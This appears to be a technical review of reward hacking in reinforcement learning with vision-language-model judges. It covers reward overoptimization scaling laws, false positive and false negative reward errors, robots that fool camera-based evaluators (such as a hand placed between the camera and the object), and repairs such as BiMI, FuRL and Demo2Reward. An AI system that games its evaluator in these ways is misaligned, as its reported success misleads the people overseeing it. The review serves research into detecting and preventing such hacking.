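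The checker's error rate before training did not reliably predict the outcome. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. Yet it produced worse models, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Some systematic errors were also hard to exploit. When the checker accepted wrong answers of a certain length, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the errors only delayed training.

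The researchers planted these flaws by hand, usually one at a time, in a single simple task. A VLM that judges robot videos could have several at once, and they may depend on the scene as well as the behaviour. RL-VLM-F succeeded despite many mislabelled pairs, which is reassuring about random errors but not about a consistent preference for one misleading view.

### How the true reward rises and then falls

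The best-known measurements of this effect also concern text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far a developer can optimise a learned reward before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of these comparisons, and then optimised a language model against the proxies.

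They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy still chooses its answers exactly as it did at the start and grows as the two sets of choices drift apart. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward followed

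$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then used it to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$, which it did accurately.

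Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. More training data generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not reach their peak noticeably sooner.

Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and a policy can then keep adding length well past the point where it helps. The misleading pose is a similar case, a rare behaviour on which the judge's usual cues fail. Random noise alone would not produce the fall. Gao and colleagues also consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for answers whose noise happens to be high, so the gold reward keeps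 rising, but more slowly than the proxy.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends this account to models that process images. The survey proposes that any reward model has to compress many requirements into one number, so quite different behaviours get the same score, and that training moves towards whichever of those behaviours is easiest to produce. This hypothesis is plausible and would explain the hovering lid, but the survey does not test it.

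*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape of curve in methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The problem therefore persists even without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, an obvious candidate for the exploited feature, did not solve it and may have made it worse.

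The main revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A divergence of $K$ allows a choice among about $e^K$ draws, but $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. Moving further from the starting policy cannot make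 up for the missing information.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. The peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain is proportional to this quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. The experiments reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train a policy. Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues used human judgements as the true reward.

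In the mathematical model, performance plateaus rather than falls when the proxy makes the best possible use of its data. Limited data caps the gain, but the decline comes from a proxy that gives high scores to answers without good evidence of their quality.

### What limited optimisation prevents

A hackable reward can still be useful if training stops early enough or the policy stays close to a good starting point. To see why with the invented judge, suppose the starting policy succeeds in 5% of episodes, strikes the pose in 1%, and fails in the ordinary way in the other 94%. A common form of training maximises the reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its initial probability times $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the behaviour's expected reward and $\lambda$ grows as the penalty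 weakens.

| Optimisation strength $\lambda$ | Success | Pose | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 8 | 76% | 23% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 29% | 71% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3% | 97% | 0.95 |

At first, optimising the judge's reward also raises the success rate, because success and the pose both earn far more than an ordinary failure, and success is the more common of the two. The pose earns 0.05 more than success, but this small difference makes it the more common outcome only under much stronger optimisation. Between $\lambda=8$ and $\lambda=100$, the expected reward rises by 0.05 while the success rate falls from 76% to 3%. A developer who watched only the reward would see slight but steady progress. Baumli and colleagues' agents may have been on the early part of such a curve.

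Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider Skalse and colleagues' condition too restrictive to describe realistic proxies. In *Correlated Proxies*, they call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and they define hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. The invented judge fits both parts of this definition, with the starting policy as the base. Its expected scores correlate with success at about 0.9 on the starting policy's behaviour, but the policy at $\lambda=100$ succeeds less often than the starting policy.

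Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. Their theory supports a penalty based on how often the new and base policies visit each situation, not just which actions they choose there. For a robot, slight changes to every movement can add up until its arm is in front of the camera. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, they found that this penalty prevented hacking better than the usual penalty, which compares only actions.

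Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty on distance from the starting policy worked much like early stopping. It made training converge sooner but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Developers would still have to know when to stop optimising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, but it requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as vectors. If the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. For a vision-language reward, a developer would have to estimate that angle from labelled behaviour, and the sample could again miss some behaviours.

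A KL limit may also fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when very large errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting policy. The reward models tested in the paper did not appear to have heavy-tailed errors. A yes-or-no judge can't have them, since its score is never wrong by more than 1, but the pose doesn't need a larger error to work.

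The starting policy matters at least as much as the limit. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model that had already learned to follow instructions, it never wrote the word "python" during training, so the flaw in the checker did no harm. A robot that starts from good demonstrations might also never exploit the flaws in its reward. A robot that starts with random movements has no good behaviour to stay close to, so a tight limit would prevent it from learning the task.

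A policy that always produces a behaviour with initial probability $p$ has a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$ from the starting policy. In the invented example, this minimum is 3.0 for constant success and 4.6 for the constant pose, so a KL limit between the two rules out the worst outcome, which is always striking the pose. But if the starting policy strikes the pose in 10% of episodes and succeeds in 5%, the pose is more frequent than success at every value of $\lambda$.

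## Which errors do vision-language rewards make, and which harm learning most?

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two recurring errors in similarity scores. Its examples come from CLIP-type models, which compare the embedding of an instruction with that of the agent's recorded behaviour.

One of these errors has been called state entanglement. Two sentences can share most of their words and still describe different outcomes, like "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". If their embeddings lie close together, the model may reward an agent for taking the wrong pill.

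The other error, composition insensitivity, affects instructions with several parts. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score for only picking up the tool. The score may also ignore order, so an agent told to turn off machinery and then perform maintenance could score well by doing the maintenance first. This problem hardly arises in a task like kneeling, where the agent only has to reach one pose.

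To test for these errors, Huang and colleagues took recordings that matched their instructions and altered either the recording or the instruction. They played recordings backwards, so that an agent climbing down a ladder appeared to climb up it. They changed instructions from "do" to "do not". They also joined two recordings and their instructions, then swapped the two halves of either the joined recording or the joined instruction, or cut one half off. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores, even though the researchers had used similar pairs as negative examples in fine-tuning.

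Some of these tests are less convincing. Pixl2R, one of the two reward models, scores only the latest frame, so it could not have detected the order of events. One test keeps both recordings but drops the second instruction. The agent still does what the remaining instruction asked before doing something else, so a high score is arguably correct.

### Training on the scores

Huang and colleagues then trained agents in three games where the built-in reward is rare. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game of ladders, ropes and locked doors. In a Minigrid task, the agent has to find several objects in different rooms and touch them in the right order. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft.

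The agents followed a written walkthrough of *Montezuma's Revenge* with 97 instructions. A VLM scored the agent's behaviour against the current instruction, and the system added that score to the game's own reward. Once the scores for an instruction totalled 2, the system moved on to the next one. An agent in the wrong place that scored 0.5 at each step could therefore collect all 2 points in four steps, and the system would treat the instruction as finished.

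The researchers compared these agents with one that had no access to the walkthrough. A method called DEIR gave this agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The scores below combine success rates on the individual instructions, and their scale differs between games.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
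| VLM, latest frame (Pixl2R) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM, several frames (ELLM-) | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The agents with VLM rewards scored on average 49% (Pixl2R) and 41% (ELLM-) lower than the novelty agent across the three games. They also did worse than the agent with no added reward, although the difference was small in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game, agents received VLM rewards across large parts of the level, including places where they had fallen off a cliff.

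False positives explain only part of the gap. In Minigrid, agents often reached the goal and got no VLM reward, which the researchers attribute to the game's abstract shapes. In Crafter, the walkthrough itself was a handicap because it had no instructions for handling zombie attacks. Even a perfect reward for following it might have produced a poor player.

The Crafter reward models had looked excellent before training, when 98% of the rewards they gave on held-out recordings were correct. (The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper's table lists an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85 for one model, but that model's listed precision and recall imply 0.98.) However, the recordings came from expert agents, and beginners do many things that experts never do.

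### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Huang and colleagues argue that they are, and support this with a theoretical analysis and experiments. They first show why rewards for intermediate steps help. When rewards are very rare, the learning algorithm has almost nothing to guide it and changes the policy more or less at random. A random walk takes about $D^2$ steps to cover a distance $D$, so reaching a goal 10 units away takes about 100 steps. With a reward after every unit, the agent needs only ten walks of about 1 step each, or about 10 steps in total, assuming the walkthrough leads fairly directly to the goal.

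The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many steps a false negative adds. If the reward model misses one intermediate success, two walks of length 1 become one of length 2, which takes 4 steps instead of 2 and raises the total from 10 to 12. If the model misses all of them, the total returns to 100.

For false positives, the researchers use a framework called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. A heuristic $h(s)$ is a guess at $V^*(s)$, the most reward an agent could still collect from situation $s$. An agent that has followed the walkthrough well so far gets a higher guess, and this guess becomes part of its reward. Errors in the guesses then contribute a "bias" to the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance. This bias is at most $(1-\beta)\gamma\,(B_1+B_2)$, where

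$$B_1=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad B_2=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and raising it gives the guesses less weight. $\tilde V^*$ is the best value achievable under the modified reward. $B_1$ measures how much the guesses underestimate in situations the best policy $\pi^*$ visits, and $B_2$ measures how much they overestimate in situations the agent's own policy $\pi$ visits. Overestimates can therefore compound, because an agent that seeks out high guesses encounters more of them.

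If the guesses are "pessimistic", $B_2$ is never positive and only $B_1$ remains. Formally, guesses are pessimistic if, in every situation, some action's immediate reward plus the discounted next guess is at least as high as the current guess. Huang and colleagues prove that a single overestimate can violate this condition. They conclude that false positives weaken the guarantee and false negatives leave it intact. They assume that each instruction has definite end states that show it has been carried out.

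The conclusion about false negatives is too strong, because underestimates can violate the condition too. Suppose the guess for one situation is correct, but the only way forward gives no immediate reward and leads to a situation that the reward model has wrongly given a 0. The next guess is then lower than the current one, which the condition doesn't allow. Underestimates also increase $B_1$. The theorem only limits how large the bias can get, so a weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. The analysis explains how false positives can compound, but it doesn't prove that they always do more harm.

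The researchers also tested their claim directly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They read the agent's position from the game and built instruction rewards with known errors. Most of the agents had a novelty bonus, this time from RND. The table shows how many runs reached the exit and the area under the reward curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster.

| Added reward | Reached the exit | Area under curve |
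|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | (all failed) |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty and correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty and small payments for getting near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty and instruction rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Small rewards for being near a target made it worthwhile for the agent to fall off a cliff if it fell close enough to the target. When instructions could earn rewards in any order, the agent kept pursuing the last one, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key. It would have earned more by completing every step, but even the novelty bonus rarely stopped it from doing this.

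(The novelty agent learned faster than the one with only correct instruction rewards because it found a shortcut. It jumped straight to a rope, while the walkthrough went by way of a ladder and a conveyor belt.)

Huang and colleagues treat the novelty-only agent as if its reward model missed every success. This agent still reached the exit every time, only a little more slowly than with correct rewards, so they conclude that false positives are worse than missed successes. But the harm from missed successes depends on how well the agent explores. Without the novelty bonus, the agent that got no instruction rewards never reached the exit, while the one that got correct rewards always did.

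A further experiment either removed a percentage of the rewards for intermediate goals or added rewards of 0.1 at seemingly random locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives harmed learning more than the missing rewards did. However, a map has many more locations than goals, so the same percentage produces more false positives than missing rewards.

Lin, Baweja and Held found the same asymmetry earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019). They trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target and randomly flipped some of its rewards. The arm learned even with a very high false negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose. They explain that an agent can still learn from the successes that are rewarded, whereas a false positive encourages it to return to the wrong place.

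Which error does more harm also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only 1 step in 100 is a success, a 10% false negative rate removes a tenth of the true rewards, while a 10% false positive rate produces about ten false rewards for every true one.

Lin and colleagues also used a technique that makes false negatives less harmful. After an attempt, the algorithm can treat the arm's final position as the target, which gives it many more successes to learn from. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds.

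They then eliminated false positives by rewarding the agent only when the camera image exactly matched the goal image. They show that a fully trained policy then needs at most $d$ extra steps to succeed, where $d$ is the largest number of steps between any two positions that count as success. Their full method also balanced positive and negative examples and discarded likely false negatives. In simulated tasks, including pushing a rope into shape, it did nearly as well as training on the true reward. On a real arm, training without these two measures diverged, which they attribute to the many negative rewards, a lot of them false. Too many false negatives can therefore still make training fail.

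*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves a similar asymmetry for a system that generates many answers and picks one that a yes-or-no judge accepts. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts wrong ones at a rate $\alpha$ but never rejects a correct one, the chance of picking a correct answer approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

When $p$ and $\alpha$ are both 5%, this is 51%, no matter how many answers the system generates. If the only errors are false negatives, the system just has to generate more answers.

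That result concerns selection, and false positives don't always harm training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), small language models learned to write code from test suites that accepted certain wrong programs every time. The models still improved, and the share of rewards that went to wrong programs stayed flat during training.

### Paying less often

Huang and colleagues' repair, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), accepts more false negatives in order to reduce false positives. The reward for behaviour $\tau$ under instruction $l$ is

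$$r(\tau,l)=\max\big(\mathbf{1}\{p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\}-p(l),\;0\big).$$

The first term is 1 if the VLM's score $p(l\mid\tau)$ reaches a threshold $\hat q$, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold using examples known to match their instructions, aiming to accept at least 90% of true matches. (Their pseudo-code uses the 90th percentile of those scores, which would reject most true matches, but they report recall of about 95% or higher.) The agent receives this reward only once, and the system then moves to the next instruction. This limits the reward from a false positive, but the system still moves on too early when one occurs.

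The second term, $p(l)$, reduces rewards that come too often. It is the share of steps at which the score reached the threshold under the previous version of the policy. If the score for "climbing the ladder" reached the threshold at 60% of steps, the reward falls to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for an instruction whose score reached it at 2% of steps.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
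|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

On average, BiMI raised the scores of Pixl2R agents by 67% and ELLM- agents by 22%, mostly because of gains in Minigrid. In Crafter it lowered them by 15% and 12%. The threshold and one-time reward alone had raised Crafter scores by 14% and 3%, but the discount more than cancelled the gain. A Crafter player has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the discount reduces the reward for frequent successes as well as frequent mistakes.

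BiMI alone did worse than the novelty bonus alone in all three games. Combining them clearly beat the novelty bonus alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, scored about the same in Minigrid, and scored much lower in Crafter. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rarer, more reliable VLM rewards gave the agent fixed targets, while the novelty bonus encouraged it to explore between them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards for falling off cliffs almost disappeared and agents got the first key more often, but no agent completed the game in the 8 million frames of training.

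### Correcting the scores

Another approach is to change the scores themselves. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call VLM rewards "fuzzy" because they capture the rough meaning of a task but miss details. In one simulated task, a robot arm with a VLM reward moved its gripper to where it would be after opening a door, without touching the handle. In another, it stopped near a window it was supposed to close.

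Fu and colleagues tested agents on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Agents trained only on Rocamonde and colleagues' CLIP-style reward solved none of them. Agents trained only on the true success reward averaged 37% success. Adding scores from LIV, a VLM designed for robotics, reduced this average to 28% and reduced success at opening the door from 50% to 0%.

Their method, FuRL, leaves the VLM unchanged and trains two small networks that adjust its embeddings. Images from successful attempts have to score higher than images from failed ones, and later images in a successful attempt higher than earlier ones. For a successful image $o^p$ and a failed one $o^n$, the penalty during training is

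$$\max\big(0,\;r(o^n)-r(o^p)+\delta\big),$$

which disappears once the successful image leads by a margin $\delta$. Until the first success, FuRL ranks images by their similarity to a picture of the goal.

An agent stuck beside the door may never have that first success. FuRL therefore adds a second agent, trained only on the true success reward, and the two take turns controlling the arm. Taking turns raised the average success rate to 54%, and adjusting the scores as well raised it to 76%. No version could insert a peg or pick up an object and place it elsewhere.

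FuRL needs the true success reward, both to label attempts and to train the agents. A simulator can supply that reward, but people use VLMs mainly to avoid needing it. Fu and colleagues' results therefore show how a VLM can speed up learning when a reliable test of success already exists.

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a VLM's scores for a correct attempt to press a button swung up and down, and often fell as the arm approached the button. They also found that image embeddings from five tasks grouped by camera angle instead of by task.

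A cosine score can fall while the arm makes progress. Suppose an image embedding has three perpendicular components: progress towards the goal, features of the starting scene, and irrelevant changes. The instruction points along the progress direction. An early image with components $(1, 1, 0)$ scores 0.71. A later one with components $(1.2, 1, 1)$ shows more progress but scores only 0.65, because the irrelevant changes turn the embedding away from the instruction.

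MARVL shrinks this irrelevant part. It divides a task into stages and draws a line between the embeddings of each stage's starting image and target image. It keeps the change along that line and multiplies all other change by $1-\alpha$. In the example, setting $\alpha=0.9$ raises the later score to 0.77, above the early one. This resembles Rocamonde and colleagues' goal-baseline correction, but MARVL applies it to each stage separately and uses target images as well as text.

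Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned their CLIP model on 500 images of scenes from several camera angles, and suppressed scores below a threshold based on the first 10,000 steps. On eight Meta-World tasks, MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than FuRL. It matched a hand-written reward on tasks such as pressing a button and did better at opening a door. Without the threshold, performance on the button task collapsed.

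The MARVL paper states that BiMI has not effectively solved the problem of false positives, but it doesn't include BiMI in its comparisons. It is also somewhat unclear how far MARVL can work without a true reward, because the paper describes MARVL as relying solely on learned signals but builds on FuRL's code, where agents also receive the success reward.

### From CLIP to current models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from CLIP-type models. Even MARVL, published in 2026, uses one of the smaller CLIP models, although Rocamonde and colleagues had already found that model size could make the difference between total failure and success. A current VLM can process several frames in order together with the full instruction, so it has a way to represent sequence and negation that a single similarity score lacks. The results with reversed and negated pairs may therefore not apply to current VLMs.

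False positives do persist in newer models. Gumbsch and colleagues trained an agent on a VLM's yes-or-no verdicts in a simulated task called Assemble-Nut. The VLM often reported success too early, and the agent learned to collect those rewards without ever completing the task. (They used this failure to motivate their method of rewriting the VLM's prompt.)

Lee and colleagues found both types of error in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data. The model gave the full 5 points to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and only 2 points to one that had pulled a drawer open as instructed. The first error resembles Huang and colleagues' example of the tool and the machine, since the robot had completed the first part of the task but not the last.

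*VLAW* (2026) uses a threshold similar to BiMI's. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM, too often answered "yes" when asked whether a robot had succeeded, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives, though the sample was only 40 hand-labelled attempts. The method works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

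Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives. With a false positive rate of 10%, a robot that starts from good demonstrations and already succeeds half the time gets about ten true rewards for each false one, while an agent that succeeds once in 100 steps gets about ten false rewards for each true one.

Their definition also counts any reward for an unfinished instruction as a false positive, which would include most progress rewards. They accept that these partial rewards can help an agent explore if the amounts are conservative. For example, if closing a pot earns 5 points, a robot that gets 4 for holding the lid just above the pot still has a reason to put the lid down, but a robot that already gets 5 for holding it there does not.

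## How do robots score well without finishing the task?

A robot can score well by appearing, from the camera's angle, to have finished the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it had grasped the object. The example came from the same project as Christiano and colleagues' method of learning a reward from human comparisons.

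The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to estimate depth.

The robot didn't need to know anything about its evaluators to do this, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward. The same can happen when a VLM replaces the human evaluators, because it also has to judge depth from flat images, often from a single camera. A person who spots the trick can rate it lower from then on, and the 2017 system kept showing its evaluators new clips as the robot's behaviour changed. But a VLM will keep making the same mistake about the same image unless someone retrains it. VLMs also make mistakes when nothing is blocking the camera.

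### A reward that rises while success stays at zero

In the Assemble-Nut experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters, received images of the attempt so far and answered 1 for finished or 0 for unfinished. Over five training runs, the reward from the VLM climbed while true success stayed at zero.

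The VLM sometimes judged the task finished while the arm was still picking up the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues also tested it on clips from three expert demonstrations, where it accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips as complete but only 0.6% of the finished ones. An arm that finished the task could therefore earn less reward on average than one that stayed at an earlier stage. The VLM was right on about 95% of the unfinished clips, so a developer who checked only those could easily have thought it worked well.

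Giving the reward at every step made the problem worse. A Meta-World episode lasts up to 100 steps in these experiments, so a pose that fools the VLM could earn the reward up to 100 times. The researchers chose this setup to make the effect easy to see. In their other experiments, the VLM judges each episode only once, at the end, which also takes far less compute.

### Searching for a better instruction

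Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the VLM's instruction before training begins and leaves the VLM unchanged. It needs a few demonstrations (three for each simulated task), with each frame labeled for whether the task is complete. The method turns a demonstration of $T$ frames into $T$ clips, the first with one frame, the second with two, and so on. Three demonstrations can therefore supply several hundred clips.

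A second VLM, the meta-critic, then proposes a new instruction. It receives the current instruction, one labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It explains the mistakes in a few sentences and rewrites the instruction. The judge scores the clips again with the new wording, which replaces the old wording only if it does better on

$$\widehat{O}(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p).$$

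Here $p$ is the instruction, TNR is the share of unfinished clips the judge rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips it accepts. The search repeats this step 100 times.

Because recognised successes have a weight of only 0.01, accepting one more of every hundred unfinished clips cancels out the entire gain from recognising every success instead of none. This weighting follows the evidence that false positives do more harm than missed successes, but it also lets an instruction that makes the judge reject everything score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers once it finds such an instruction, so the researchers run it ten times, five with each of two meta-critics, and keep the best result.

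The table shows the percentage of clips that the judge accepted before and after the search.

| Task | Unfinished, before | Finished, before | Unfinished, after | Finished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1 | 100 | 0 | 68.8 |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 14.9 |
| Stick-Pull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4 | 33.3 | 0 | 6.7 |

In PickPlace-Can, the robot has to put a can into the right container. With the original instruction, the judge accepted all of the finished clips but also about a quarter of the unfinished ones. With the new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips, but only 68.8% of the finished ones. On NutAssembly-Square, the search cut the false positive rate from 1.4% to zero, but the resulting judge accepted only one finished clip in fifteen.

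That loss may matter less in training than the table suggests. The new instructions for both tasks require the gripper to have released the object, so the judge may be rejecting clips that end just as the object settles into place. During training, it judges only the end of the episode, when the robot has had more time to release the object.

The zeros offer limited reassurance because Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the same clips they used to choose the instruction, and neighbouring clips from one demonstration are almost identical. All the clips also come from successful attempts, so they show a can on its way into the container but probably never one left balanced on the rim.

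Some of the new instructions are also strange. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout. One version of the instruction for closing a box also requires the box to be off the table, which nobody had asked for. Another describes a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such descriptions match how the VLM perceives the scene. If so, the search finds wording that makes this VLM give the right answers on these demonstrations, but that wording doesn't necessarily state the user's intent more fully. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction could stop working if the visual conditions change.

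### What the new instructions did for training

Training policies on Demo2Reward's rewards raised success by up to 40% on four Meta-World tasks and beat every other VLM reward in the comparison. On the coffee task, it came close to training on the true reward. It also beat using the original instruction on both tasks from RoboMimic, another set of simulated tasks. New searches on two of the tasks produced different instructions but similar success rates, even with the instruction to get the box off the table.

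However, the main learning algorithm first trains a policy to imitate demonstrations, then trains a second policy by reinforcement learning. At each step, the robot takes whichever of the two policies' proposed actions has the higher expected reward. A robot that already moves roughly like the expert is less likely to discover poses that are missing from the demonstrations.

Gumbsch and colleagues also tried simpler ways to improve the judge on two of the tasks. Asking it to explain its answer, showing it a successful example, and giving it the full video instead of five frames each led to worse policies. A version of the model with 32 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion, and sometimes did worse.

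For the real robot that puts a lid on a pot, the researchers recorded 20 demonstrations and used 10 of them to rewrite the instruction. After about 100 episodes, the policy trained with the rewritten instruction had a 20% higher success rate than one trained with the original. Averaged over three runs, it did about as well as a policy trained on the researchers' own success check.

That check covers only the position of the robot's hand. The policy's actions are also changes in hand position, so it is unclear whether the arm could let go of the lid, which the new instruction requires.

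### Retraining the VLM on robot recordings

Other teams retrain the VLM itself. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward, a version of Qwen3-VL, on a large set of robot videos scored from 1 to 5. Robometer also learns from comparisons between recordings. Robo-Dopamine estimates how much progress a robot has made between two frames.

*Large Reward Models* describes training a reward model on 24 sources: 20 collections of real robot recordings, two of people handling objects, and two simulators. Each frame's label is how far through the recording it comes, in steps of a tenth, so no person has to score the frames. These labels are accurate only if the recording shows steady progress towards success. If the data included a recording of a robot going through the right motions without holding the object, its frames would get the same labels as those of a successful attempt.

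Three separate models, each trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, estimate progress, decide whether a task is complete, and pick which of two frames is closer to the goal. Robot training barely changed the completion model's accuracy, which went from 69.2% to 69.4%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the progress model's average error fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and the share of frames it scored within 0.2 of the label rose from 42% to 51%.

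An average error of 0.30 is large. If the test frames are spread evenly over the recordings, a model that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of 0.27. That model would still be useless as a reward, because it would score every situation the same. For training, average error matters less than whether successes score higher than failures. The progress model did well on this, with about an 87% chance of ranking a success above a failure on a robot policy's attempts in simulation.

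The next table shows the results of taking a policy that had already learned from demonstrations and training it further on different rewards in the ManiSkill3 simulator.

| Reward used for further training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6 |
| RoboReward | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL without robot training, progress | 54.4 |
| *Large Reward Models*, sum of all three | 55.3 |
| Robometer | 57.4 |
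| *Large Reward Models*, progress | 58.9 |
| Simulator's true reward | 60.7 |

Training with the progress model produced about two thirds of the gain from the true reward. But each result comes from a single trained policy, and scores varied by 1 to 3 percentage points between evaluations, so a second training run could change how the rewards rank. Even the true reward added only 5 points, so none of these policies improved much, and they had limited opportunity to find an exploit.

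Another result suggests that the policy hadn't learned to earn high scores from failed attempts. When the researchers tested the same progress model on the policy's attempts after reinforcement learning, the chance that the model ranked a success above a failure rose to 95%. If the policy had learned to exploit the model, that figure should have fallen.

### Choosing which attempts to copy

On real robots, *Large Reward Models* uses the progress model to select training examples rather than to provide a live reward. The starting policy made 60 attempts at each task, the model scored them, and the policy then learned to imitate the better ones. The table gives success rates in percent, from 60 trials each.

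| Task | Before | Qwen3-VL chose | Progress model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38 | 45 | 57 |
| Can onto cube | 43 | 32 | 55 |
| Open drawer | 47 | 18 | 62 |
| Tissue out of box | 8 | 95 | 88 |

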